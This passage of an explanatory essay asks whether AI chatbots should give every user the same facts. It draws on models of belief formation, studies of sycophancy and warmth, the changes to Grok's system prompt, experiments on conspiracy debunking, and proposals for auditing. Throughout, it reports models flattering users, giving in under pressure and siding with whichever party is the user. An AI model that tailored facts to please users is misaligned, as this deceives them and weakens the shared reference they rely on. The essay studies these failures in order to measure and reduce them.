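Suppose 200 people live north of a river and 100 live south of it, and people are five times as likely to listen to a given person on their own side as to one on the other. The north should have 66.7 per cent of the influence on the final belief. Without any AI it gets 75.9 per cent, because northerners mostly repeat each other's views and southerners hear a lot of northerners. Now add an AI that gives the north exactly two-thirds of the weight in its training. The formula in the paper gives these results.

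| How much people rely on the AI | North's influence, fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | North's influence, slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on both sides | 71.3% | 68.2% |
| 10% in the north, 60% in the south | 77.3% | 71.1% |

When both sides rely on the AI equally, it brings the town closer to the ideal at either speed. But if the south relies on it much more, the fast version does worse than no AI at all. It keeps absorbing beliefs that northerners have already reinforced among themselves and passes them to southerners, who repeat them back to the AI. The slow version keeps more of what people knew before it began to influence them.

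A developer doesn't know exactly who listens to whom or how much each group relies on its model. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues therefore look for training weights that would improve learning across a whole range of towns. They prove that a range of such weights exists below a certain updating speed, and that essentially none exist above it. Bad weights can do harm at any speed. In this example, an AI that gave the north more than 80 per cent of the training weight would leave the town worse informed than if it had no AI.

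The result is about a closed loop, in which no new evidence arrives after the start. But a real town gets new crash figures every year, and a model that updated slowly would report them late. Developers should probably update models quickly on police records and slowly, or not at all, on people's opinions of what the records show.

### Local sources are not flatterers

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. Suppose only northerners have first-hand evidence about the camera road, and only southerners about a flooded underpass. A local source for each topic, such as a neighbourhood newspaper, uses evidence only from the people who know about it. In the model, these local sources improve what everyone learns about both topics. If one global AI replaces them, learning gets worse on at least one topic. The global AI uses the same training weights for everything,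 so giving the north more weight improves its answers about the cameras but worsens its answers about the underpass.

This is a real danger for a model that treats every text alike, but the proof assumes fixed weights. A developer could train a model to trust northerners about the cameras and southerners about the underpass, and it could still give everyone the same answers. The proof also assumes that uninformed people start with a belief of zero, which dilutes what others know. In practice, many people who know nothing about an underpass would say so.

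Local sources and tailored answers are both alternatives to one global answer, but this result isn't an argument for tailoring. A neighbourhood newspaper specializes in a subject, and Ruth and Tom can both buy it and read the same report. A flattering AI adapts to its user instead, repeating Ruth's own view of the underpass back to her even if she has never been there.

Suppose, in the same equations, that each person's AI flattered them by returning their current belief, and that everyone relied on it equally. People would listen to their neighbours less in each round, so the town would take longer to agree, but the north would still have 75.9 per cent of the influence. If some people relied on the flatterer more than others did, they would become more stubborn and gain influence over the rest, regardless of how much they knew.

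### When good personal advice uses up shared knowledge

Tailored advice can damage the knowledge people share, even when the advice is accurate. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as which measures slow traffic, is useful to everyone. Specific knowledge, such as how drivers behave outside Ruth's house, is useful only to her, and only when combined with general knowledge.

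When Ruth studies her street, she learns about her own problem and also adds a little to what the town knows about traffic. She does it for her own sake and ignores the benefit to others, as in the earlier example of users choosing tailored answers. Meanwhile the town's general knowledge goes out of date. If X is its precision, then

next period's X = 1 / (1/(X + new learning) + drift),

where drift measures how quickly the world changes. With a drift of 0.1 and no new learning, a precision of 5 falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2.

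Now an AI gives each resident accurate advice about their own street. They study less, because the AI has already done the part they cared about. General knowledge shrinks, which makes studying one's own street less useful, so people study even less. In the model, this continues until general knowledge disappears if the AI's advice is accurate enough and a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 4 per cent. The advice is then useless, because nobody has the general knowledge needed to apply it. If effort is less responsive to reward, general knowledge shrinks as the AI improves but doesn't disappear.

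As personal advice becomes more accurate, people's welfare can therefore rise at first and eventually fall. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider a regulator that withholds personal advice until general knowledge has recovered, then limits how accurate the advice can be. This policy would be hard to defend to someone who needs the advice today. By contrast, pooling general knowledge among more people always makes everyone better off in their model.

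The main version of the model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is plausible for driving habits on Ruth's street but not for mathematics, where AI systems now prove new theorems. The paper also considers the case where AI produces some general knowledge of its own. The stock of general knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, though better personal advice still reduces it.

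Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite evidence that people have become less active on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, because they ask AI instead. Research on Wikipedia suggests a similar decline on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. This evidence counts against uniform answers as well as tailored ones, because a programmer who gets a correct answer of either kind from a chatbot has no reason to post the question publicly.

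The two theories differ on how a good shared answer affects people's own efforts to learn. In Morris and Shin's theory, it replaces private information about the same fact, so people have less reason to collect any, while in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's, it makes a different kind of private information more useful. Both could be right about the same town. Tom may stop counting crashes once the model can give him the count, but if he also learns from it which measures slow traffic, he has more reason to find out what is wrong with his own street.

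The two Acemoglu papers also seem to conflict, since one favours local sources and the other favours pooling as widely as possible, but they concern different kinds of information. Wide pooling always helps when people contribute fresh evidence from their own efforts, but it can do harm when they contribute beliefs that the AI has already influenced. A model that draws on many independent observations is therefore a better common reference than one that summarizes what its own users are saying.

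### Who can change the answer?

An error shared by all of a model's users can be accidental, but the model's owner can also introduce one deliberately. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that users soon saw its answers shift to the right. *The New York Times* later put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of these instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that some of the changes came directly after Musk complained.

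The company's control was imperfect. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Even so, a newspaper owner who wanted a new slant would have to persuade or replace many journalists, while a few lines of instructions can affect millions of conversations at once. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that several parties can change a system prompt at any time, and that users can't see the change or its effects. They may attribute the result to the model itself. Timoneda could compare Grok's political answers across two releases only by having saved conversations with the older one.

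This is a strong argument against everyone depending on one company, but it does little to support tailoring. A tailored model also has an owner, and tailoring makes it easier for the owner to hide a slant. The owner could show it to undecided voters and keep it from the people able to expose it, as Evans and colleagues warned about lies. Several competing models, each giving all its own users the same answer, would be better protection. Competition keeps any single owner from changing every answer, though it won't remove mistakes that the models share, just as having three networks didn't stop American television from relying on the same official sources.

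### Would tailoring cure shared error?

Flattery avoids one of the harms in this section. If a model tells each of the 100 residents that their own estimate is right, their errors stay independent and the average of their estimates is still typically off by 1, compared with 4 under the uniform model. But the flattering model adds no evidence, so the average would have been just as accurate without it. Each resident is also still off by 10, and probably more confident.

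Flattery can also create new variety, but that variety is worthless. In the earlier example based on *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 1,000 residents who each gave the cameras a 60 per cent chance of working drifted apart while their average stayed the same. In the first round, 600 say the cameras work and 400 say they don't. If a fact favours the cameras 60 per cent of the time when they work and 40 per cent when they don't, 360 of the first group and 160 of the second hear a favourable fact. These 520 raise their estimate to 69 per cent, and the other 480 lower theirs to 50 per cent. This would happen whether or not the cameras worked, so the new variety contains no information about the road.

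Sycophancy also can't vary the answers given to people who have no view. If Ruth and Tom both ask how many crashes there were in 2019, and neither has any idea, even the most sycophantic model has no opinion to agree with. It gives them both the figure it has, and if that figure is wrong, they are both wrong. Tailoring therefore leaves shared errors in place for the people least able to spot them.

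Real models do more than flatter. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a clearly sycophantic chatbot still improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, so it must have given them some real information. But a model that does this can also pass on the same mistakes to many users. Partial flattery therefore offers only partial protection against shared mistakes, and it makes the answers less reliable.

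There are better ways to keep people's judgments independent, and on questions of value there may be no shared error. On a question of fact, the council could ask residents for their own estimates before they consult the model, then combine the average of those estimates with the model's figure, weighting each by its accuracy. If the residents' errors were independent, the model would get only about 4 per cent of the weight, and the council would typically be off by slightly less than 1. This works only if the model is truthful about how uncertain its figure is and residents keep collecting information of their own.

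## Which differences between users' answers do no harm?

People who defend tailoring, few of whom defend flattery, point out that users differ in knowledge, language, circumstances and values, so an answer that suits one person can be useless to another. If a model gave everyone the same text, Ruth and Tom could easily compare their answers, but many users would get little from it.

HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes a February 2025 test in which five popular chatbots gave health answers about as hard to read as university coursework. Newer models may write more simply. But if a model gives everyone the same difficult paragraph, a reader who left school at 16 can't use it.

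A text that everyone can read may also fail to persuade the people who most need it. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports on two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some discussed their theory with a chatbot that responded to their own reasons for believing it, while others all read the same fact sheet with 15 cited facts. The chatbot lowered confidence in the theories by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat about pets, and was roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet.

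Caulfield's *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful* defends tailoring on different grounds, arguing that software often has to take its users at their word. In one imagined example, a user who expects a new contract enters next year's income into an AI spreadsheet, which rejects the figure because the user earned half as much last year and it can find no contract. In a real example, Caulfield was building a tool that looks up film scenes and asked it about a scene from *Romancing the Stone* that was on television at that moment. The model replied that the scene probably didn't exist and that Caulfield had misremembered it. Yet the same tool needs to correct people who mix up two characters. A rule that the model must always correct mistaken users can't work, because the model is sometimes wrong about who is mistaken.

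Most of this is not sycophancy as defined here, because a report of what is on the screen is evidence. Reports are harder to handle when users would also like them to be true. In Klem and Peters's paired quarrels, the models cleared both the mother and her child. A model can't determine whose account is right, but it can state what its verdict depends on. For example, it could tell the mother that she did nothing wrong if her child knew there was food in the fridge. If she showed the child this answer, the two of them would at least know which fact they disagreed about.

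### Laying two answers side by side

A simple test can separate most harmless differences from harmful ones. If two users' answers don't contradict each other, and neither omits a fact in the other that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion, the answers can still serve as a common reference, however different they look.

We can also put this as a rule about what may affect the conclusion:

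conclusion = f(question, evidence, circumstances).

The function f has to be the same for everyone. The conclusion may depend on a user's circumstances, but not on their opinions or political identity, except where the question is about those opinions.

A child and a doctor ask whether a vaccine is safe. Suppose it causes a severe allergic reaction about once in a million doses. The doctor gets this figure and a list of people who shouldn't have the vaccine. The child reads that it is very safe, that it may make their arm sore, and that they should tell the nurse about any allergies. These answers pass the test. They would fail if the child were told that the vaccine can't hurt anyone, which would contradict the doctor's answer, or if the child's answer left out allergies, which could matter a great deal to an allergic child. A simple answer can leave out most of the detail, but it has to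 keep any exception that might apply to the reader.

Two patients ask a model whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. It tells one yes and the other no, because the second has kidney disease and doctors generally advise people with that condition against the drug. If each answer includes its reason, both patients can see that the same rule produced both answers. If the model used a stored medical history without mentioning it, the answers would seem to contradict each other and the patients could not reconcile them. Tailoring to circumstances is therefore safest when the answer includes the circumstances it is based on.

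Suppose a town had 1,600 burglaries ten years ago, 1,000 the year before last and 1,100 last year. The model tells the mayor's critic that burglary rose 10 per cent last year, and tells the mayor's supporter that it has fallen 31 per cent in ten years. Both answers are accurate, but they fail because each leaves out a fact that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. The model should give each of them both figures, though it can start with the one that person asked about.

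Partisans will disagree about which other facts are essential, and the test can't fully settle that. But when two users differ only in their politics, the model should give both the same essential facts. If it tells the mayor's supporter about the ten-year fall, it should tell the critic too. This rule would be too strict for the child and the doctor, who need different amounts of detail.

If a model tells one user that abortion is wrong and another that it isn't, it has contradicted itself. It can avoid this by setting out both sides for everyone or by taking no position with anyone. Defenders of tailoring can reasonably object that this isn't much help to someone who already has moral commitments. A Catholic who wants to think through what her Church teaches, for example, may not want a survey of secular ethics. The model can reason from Catholic teaching for her without contradicting what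 it tells anyone else, as long as it makes clear that it is doing so. An atheist could accept the same answer as an accurate account of what the Church holds. The medical facts, such as how far a fetus has developed at 12 weeks, should be the same in every answer.

### Different arguments, same conclusion

The best evidence that tailoring can support a common reference comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true and none false.

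Suppose Ruth and Tom both think the moon landings were fake, Ruth because the flag seemed to wave and Tom because governments lie. The model tells Ruth that a rod along the top held the flag out. It tells Tom that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over 50 years. The answers contain different facts, but they pass the side-by-side test because both support the conclusion that the landings were real. If Ruth and Tom compared answers, each would have one more reason to accept that conclusion.

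*Science* has issued an expression of concern about the original study, which it published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and its analysis code applied different screening criteria, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, released in September 2026, include 2,044 believers in the main analyses and still show a reduction of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

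In *Just the Facts* (2026), the original researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, also repeated the experiment with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it works. Participants began at about 80 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
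| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
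| Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, though the first experiment could have missed differences of up to about half the standard effect. The models told to inform or to be brief made much less effort to build rapport but worked about as well. A single message had roughly four-fifths of the effect of a conversation. The fact sheet in the earlier comparison was also a single text, so it probably did poorly more because it didn't address people's own reasons than because it wasn't a conversation.

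Tailored arguments may also help when users distrust the AI. Ruth got little from a bare verdict when she suspected the developer of favouring the authorities, but an argument she can check for herself depends less on her trust in its source. The researchers pooled three experiments and found that even people with fairly low trust in AI moved about 11 points further than the control group.

Even with these effects, most people stay on the side they started on. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of those who began above the midpoint ended below it after the standard conversation. The psychologist Robbie Sutton, quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, thinks the psychological needs behind such beliefs remain.

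The same technique can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When told to use only accurate claims, the model raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0.

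An instruction to be accurate gives the truth a large advantage, but a model can still mislead people somewhat while making mostly accurate claims. Tailoring arguments to the user is safe only if the evidence, not the user, determines the conclusion. A sycophantic model that was equally good at tailoring arguments would be worse than one that simply agreed, because it would give Ruth and Tom persuasive cases for opposite conclusions, each built around that person's own reasons. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for the conspiracy theories, which suggests that developers can prevent at least the most blatant version of this.

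### Can a model be warm without losing accuracy?

Ruth can choose a gentle model and Tom a blunt one without harming their common reference if tone affects only the delivery. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) cast doubt on that condition in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with known answers.

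The final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), reports that the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average. The gap rose to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone didn't seem to explain the errors.

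*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. The researchers trained three small models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, using either the original replies or warmer rewrites. The original replies did about as much damage as the warm ones, and sometimes more. One model's score on school maths problems fell by 27 points after training on the original replies and by 23 after the warm ones. They conclude that the main problem is training on long, casual chats and then testing on short factual questions.

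This doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models performed so well. Perhaps rewriting improves the replies in other ways. Both the warm and cold replies in the *Nature* study were rewrites, whereas Shi and colleagues compared warm rewrites with untouched originals, so better writing may have hidden some of the harm from warmth in their results. The two studies also used mostly different models.

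A second experiment by Shi and colleagues makes their title look too strong. When they trained models only on warm replies, using a new training set that resembled the test questions, most measures of accuracy changed little. But all three models scored lower, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. That test has only 125 questions, so the smallest fall could be due to chance. Each model scored higher on it when trained to fit its tone to the subject, such as direct for maths and warm for emotional support, than when trained to be warm throughout. Warmth probably reduces general accuracy less than the *Nature* paper suggests, but using it everywhere may make a model more likely to say things it otherwise treats as false.

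These experiments used small or older models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing for agreement. An AI judge scored sycophancy separately from coldness, which includes ignoring or distorting feelings the user has shared. The table shows how often two of the models failed under different instructions.

| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold |
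|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accurate and warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Telling these two models to be both accurate and warm removed more than half of their sycophancy without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote this instruction with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere. Both models were still more than twice as sycophantic with this instruction as when they were told to put accuracy first.

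The conversations were designed to provoke sycophancy, so these rates would be lower in ordinary use. But if Ruth chose the warm version of GPT-6 Astra and Tom chose the blunt one, the model would be more likely to give in to Ruth when she insisted that the cameras were useless. A setting meant to change only the tone of her answers would then have changed the information she got about the road.

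## How can a developer keep answers uniform, and how can outsiders check?

A developer that wants to give Ruth and Tom the same facts has to work at it if a setting meant only to change the tone can also change what Ruth learns about the road. It can write the requirement down, train its models to meet it, and measure how often they fail. Outsiders also need a way to check, because neither neighbour can see the other's chats.

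### What have developers promised?

In October 2025, OpenAI came close to promising every user the same facts. For questions with objective answers, its *Model Spec* (2025) required that "the factual aspects" of a reply stay the same however the user phrases the question. OpenAI also told the model not to change its stance just to agree with the user.

The rule against sycophancy covers Ruth's leading question, but it doesn't mention her identity or what the product remembers about her. OpenAI partly addressed this by limiting personalization. In its own products, personalization may override only the weakest tier of instructions, and the sycophancy rule is in a stronger tier. ChatGPT's memory of Ruth therefore shouldn't change the facts she gets. But a business that builds an app on the model can explicitly turn off the sycophancy rule, and OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, such businesses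 to respect the limit on personalization.

The revision of 29 October 2026 deals with memory more directly. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies. The good reply describes how both supporters and critics see the decision, while the bad one gives only the critics' version. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers may ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI adds that users should never have to wonder whether they would get a better answer without personalization.

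thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That seems fair here. A reply could mention both sides and still give the Democrat the critics' best argument and the supporters' worst.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 takes a different approach, putting more weight on character and judgment than on rules. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid even white lies, to match its confidence to the evidence, and not to flatter people. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. Claude talks to so many people that Anthropic also worries about its influence on public reasoning, including the danger that people's views will become more alike. A model that met all these standards would seldom give Ruth and Tom conflicting facts, but Anthropic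 doesn't explicitly promise that they will get the same ones.

OpenAI's commitment is therefore more specific, but neither company guarantees every user the same factual content. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says the goal on contested topics is to help users explore several perspectives rather than to offer "a single answer". This is compatible with uniform truthfulness as long as Ruth and Tom get the same perspectives and facts.

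OpenAI also concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. On the day it published the revision, it made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its Free and Go plans and for people who hadn't signed in. Releasebot notes that the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans didn't change. A Plus subscriber and a free user may therefore now get different amounts of flattery.

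A July 2025 executive order, which Banyas and colleagues quote, requires the models that US government agencies buy to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Banyas and colleagues reasonably infer that the facts should stay the same whoever asks, but the quoted requirement doesn't mention differences between users. Under the order, developers must also keep partisan judgments out of a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them, so a model may still give a slant that the user has requested. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts, get documentation about the models, and give users a way to report bad answers. Neither the order nor this guidance limits how often two users may get conflicting facts.

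### Training on swapped users

A developer can turn the swapped-user test into a training method. The model first answers a question with no information about the user. The developer then adds Ruth's opinion to the question and trains the model to give its original answer, then repeats this with Tom's opinion. The aim is to bring P(answer | question, Ruth) and P(answer | question, Tom) as close as possible to P(answer | question, no user).

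Chua, Rees and colleagues tried this in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), training GPT-3.5 Turbo on questions in which the user suggested an answer. The rate of biased reasoning fell by 86 per cent on types of question that weren't in the training, and by an average of 37 per cent for kinds of bias that the training hadn't covered. A developer who trains a model to ignore stated opinions therefore can't assume that it will also ignore party labels or stored memories.

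This training makes answers more alike, but it doesn't make them true. If the model gets a question wrong when it has no information about the user, it learns to give everyone that wrong answer. Its answer to an unknown user may not be neutral either, since Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that models infer who is asking. Where the facts are known, the developer can instead train the model to give an answer that has been checked against them.

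A model could also learn to ignore everything users tell it. When Ruth pastes in a corrected crash count, the answer should change. The training set therefore needs some pairs in which the added text contains real evidence that changes the right answer.

### Hiding the user from the model

Telling the model to disregard what it knows about the user is an easier remedy, but Christian and Mazor (2026) found in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that it works badly. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. The table shows the average distance, in log-odds, between a model's answers with these details and its answers without them. A model that ignored the details completely would score 0.

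| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a version without them, after seeing the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those of a model that really didn't know. The instructions reduced favouritism towards particular groups, but they also changed the answers in other ways, often making the models more likely to answer yes.

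To test for sycophancy, Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up. Every prompt gave both sides' accounts in full, and only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. GPT-4.1's log-odds of backing a given side were 9.34 higher on average when that side was the user's, enough to raise a 1 per cent chance of support to 99 per cent. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.94. If Ruth and Tom both consulted a model with that instruction, it would tend to tell each of them that the other was right.

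The researchers then gave each dispute to a fresh copy of the model, with the parties relabelled as, for example, Person D and Person Q. The original model saw this blind copy's verdict before it answered. GPT-4.1 adopted the verdict 79 per cent of the time overall, 83 per cent when the verdict favoured the user and 76 per cent when it didn't. So some sycophancy remained, although much less than with instructions alone. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That may be too strong, because a model could also be weighing the copy's verdict against its own biased first impression.

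When the models had to decide whether to consult a blind copy about a dispute, they rarely did, and when they did, they often sent it too little information. Building the step into the software would be safer. The blind copy would settle the verdict and the main facts, and the model that has Ruth's information would choose only the wording. This takes extra computing and makes users wait longer.

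Deciding what to hide is difficult. The software has to remove Ruth's opinion of the cameras but keep her corrected crash count, and remove a patient's politics but keep any mention of kidney disease. If another model does the editing, it may summarize Ruth's message in her favour. A developer can test for this by having that model edit messages that argue opposite sides from the same facts, then comparing the results.

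Developers need to sort what a model remembers about a user in the same way. Infobae describes an example from the new Spec in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets the person correct it. A product could keep such circumstances separate from the user's opinions, and leave the opinions out when the question is factual. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, which were designed to draw undeserved agreement, including a profile of the user raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Leaving the profile out should lower the rate by about that much on similar questions, and by far more for the worst models.

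Giving the model a political identity of its own doesn't seem to help much. Fu and colleagues told five models to act as a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character. The role moved each model's starting position but had little effect on how far the user's identity or opinion then shifted that position.

### What developers test themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging in wording from neutral to politically charged. A grading model scores each answer for five faults: expressing personal political opinions, covering one side more fully than the other, inflaming the user, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. It also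 reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors.

These results show some progress, but the wording of a question still affected the answer, which OpenAI's rule forbids for factual content. The evaluation also scores each answer separately, so Ruth's and Tom's answers could both look acceptable even if they left out different crash figures.

Anthropic's evaluation, published in November 2025 as *Measuring political bias in Claude*, compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides, such as for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one defending Republican health policy. A grading model judges whether both requests got equally good help. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 per cent of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 per cent, compared with 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok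 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

This is a good test of whether a model serves both sides equally well, but a sycophantic model could get a perfect score by writing Ruth and Tom equally persuasive essays for opposite conclusions. That is fine when both have asked for an essay, but it would be a failure if they had asked whether the cameras work.

Both companies tested models that are now old, and high scores on such tests don't rule out tailoring in newer models. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' 2026 tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna still gave liberals and conservatives answers more than half a point apart on a five-point scale.

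Outsiders can also test a company against its own published rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework for how the company's models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) describes the first systematic audit of companies' models against their published specifications. One model writes test prompts for each statement in a specification, the model under test answers them, and a judge model decides whether each answer complies. In the main tests, the model under test was also the judge. The audit covered 16 models from six developers and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. It too judges each answer separately, so it can't detect two answers that are each acceptable but conflict with each other.

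### Working through an audit

An audit of uniformity has to compare answers given to different users. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 factual questions and asks each one several times as Ruth and several times as Tom. Two answers to the same question conflict 3 per cent of the time when both go to the same person, and 8 per cent of the time when one goes to Ruth and the other to Tom. The 3 per cent is chance variation, so the other 5 percentage points are an estimate of tailoring.

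It isn't quite the share of questions on which the model tailors its verdict, though. Let p be the probability that the model says yes to Tom on some question, and q the probability that it says yes to Ruth. Then

conflict between users = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average conflict with the same user = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

excess = (p − q)².

The excess is the square of the gap between the two users. An average excess of 5 points could mean that the model always gives Ruth and Tom opposite answers on 5% of questions and treats them alike on the rest, or that the probabilities differ by about 62 points on 13% of questions. A small gap on every question can't explain it, because the model would then contradict itself with the same user far more than 3% of the time. The auditor should so look for a small group of questions with large gaps and find out what they have in common.

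Squaring also makes small gaps hard to see. If the model said yes to Tom 60 per cent of the time and to Ruth 50 per cent of the time on every question, the excess would be only 1 point. Comparing the two rates directly would show the 10-point gap, and whether the model moves towards each user's view or away from it.

The auditor also needs enough questions to estimate the excess precisely. With 1,000 questions and one pair of each kind per question, the auditor could estimate that the true excess is between roughly 3 and 7 points. With 100 questions, the range would be about −1 to 11, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the model treats both users alike.

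The choice of questions can easily determine the result. A model will look uniform if the auditor asks about capital cities, and tailored if every question is about abortion. The auditor could draw one sample at random from what people ask and another from questions of fact that divide people politically, and report the results separately. In the divisive sample, the evidence should favour each side about equally often, because otherwise a model that always backed one side could score well on accuracy. The auditor should also fix the questions and the scoring before seeing any answers, and test several kinds of cue about the user.

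An auditor who checked only the verdicts would miss slanted emphasis. For each question, the auditor can also list the facts a reasonable reader would need, such as the fall in injury crashes, the smaller fall on roads without cameras and the rise in rear-end collisions. If Ruth's answers omit the fall in injury crashes more often than Tom's do, the model is tailoring its emphasis.

### Why accuracy has to count

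A model can pass a test of uniformity by giving everyone the same wrong answer or by never taking a position. Banyas and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark compares the facts different people get but doesn't check whether those facts are right. An auditor can catch both problems by asking the model for probabilities and scoring them against the truth. A common score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), with lower scores being better.

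| Model | Conflict between Ruth and Tom | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confident in the same answer for both, and right 90% of the time | None | 0.09 |
| Always says 50% | None | 0.25 |
| 90% confident in whatever the user believes | Always | 0.41 |
| 90% confident in the same answer for both, and right 40% of the time | None | 0.49 |

Three of these models are perfectly uniform, but only one of them is a useful reference.

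The evasive model is the more likely problem, because a developer can easily avoid complaints by having the model decline to answer. In Timoneda's tests, Gemma withheld a position from climate sceptics nearly half the time. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models to give clear answers without "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view, and treated a refusal to discuss a polarizing subject as an agenda in itself. Auditors should report how often a model takes a position alongside how often it is right, though 50 per cent is the right answer when the evidence is evenly balanced.

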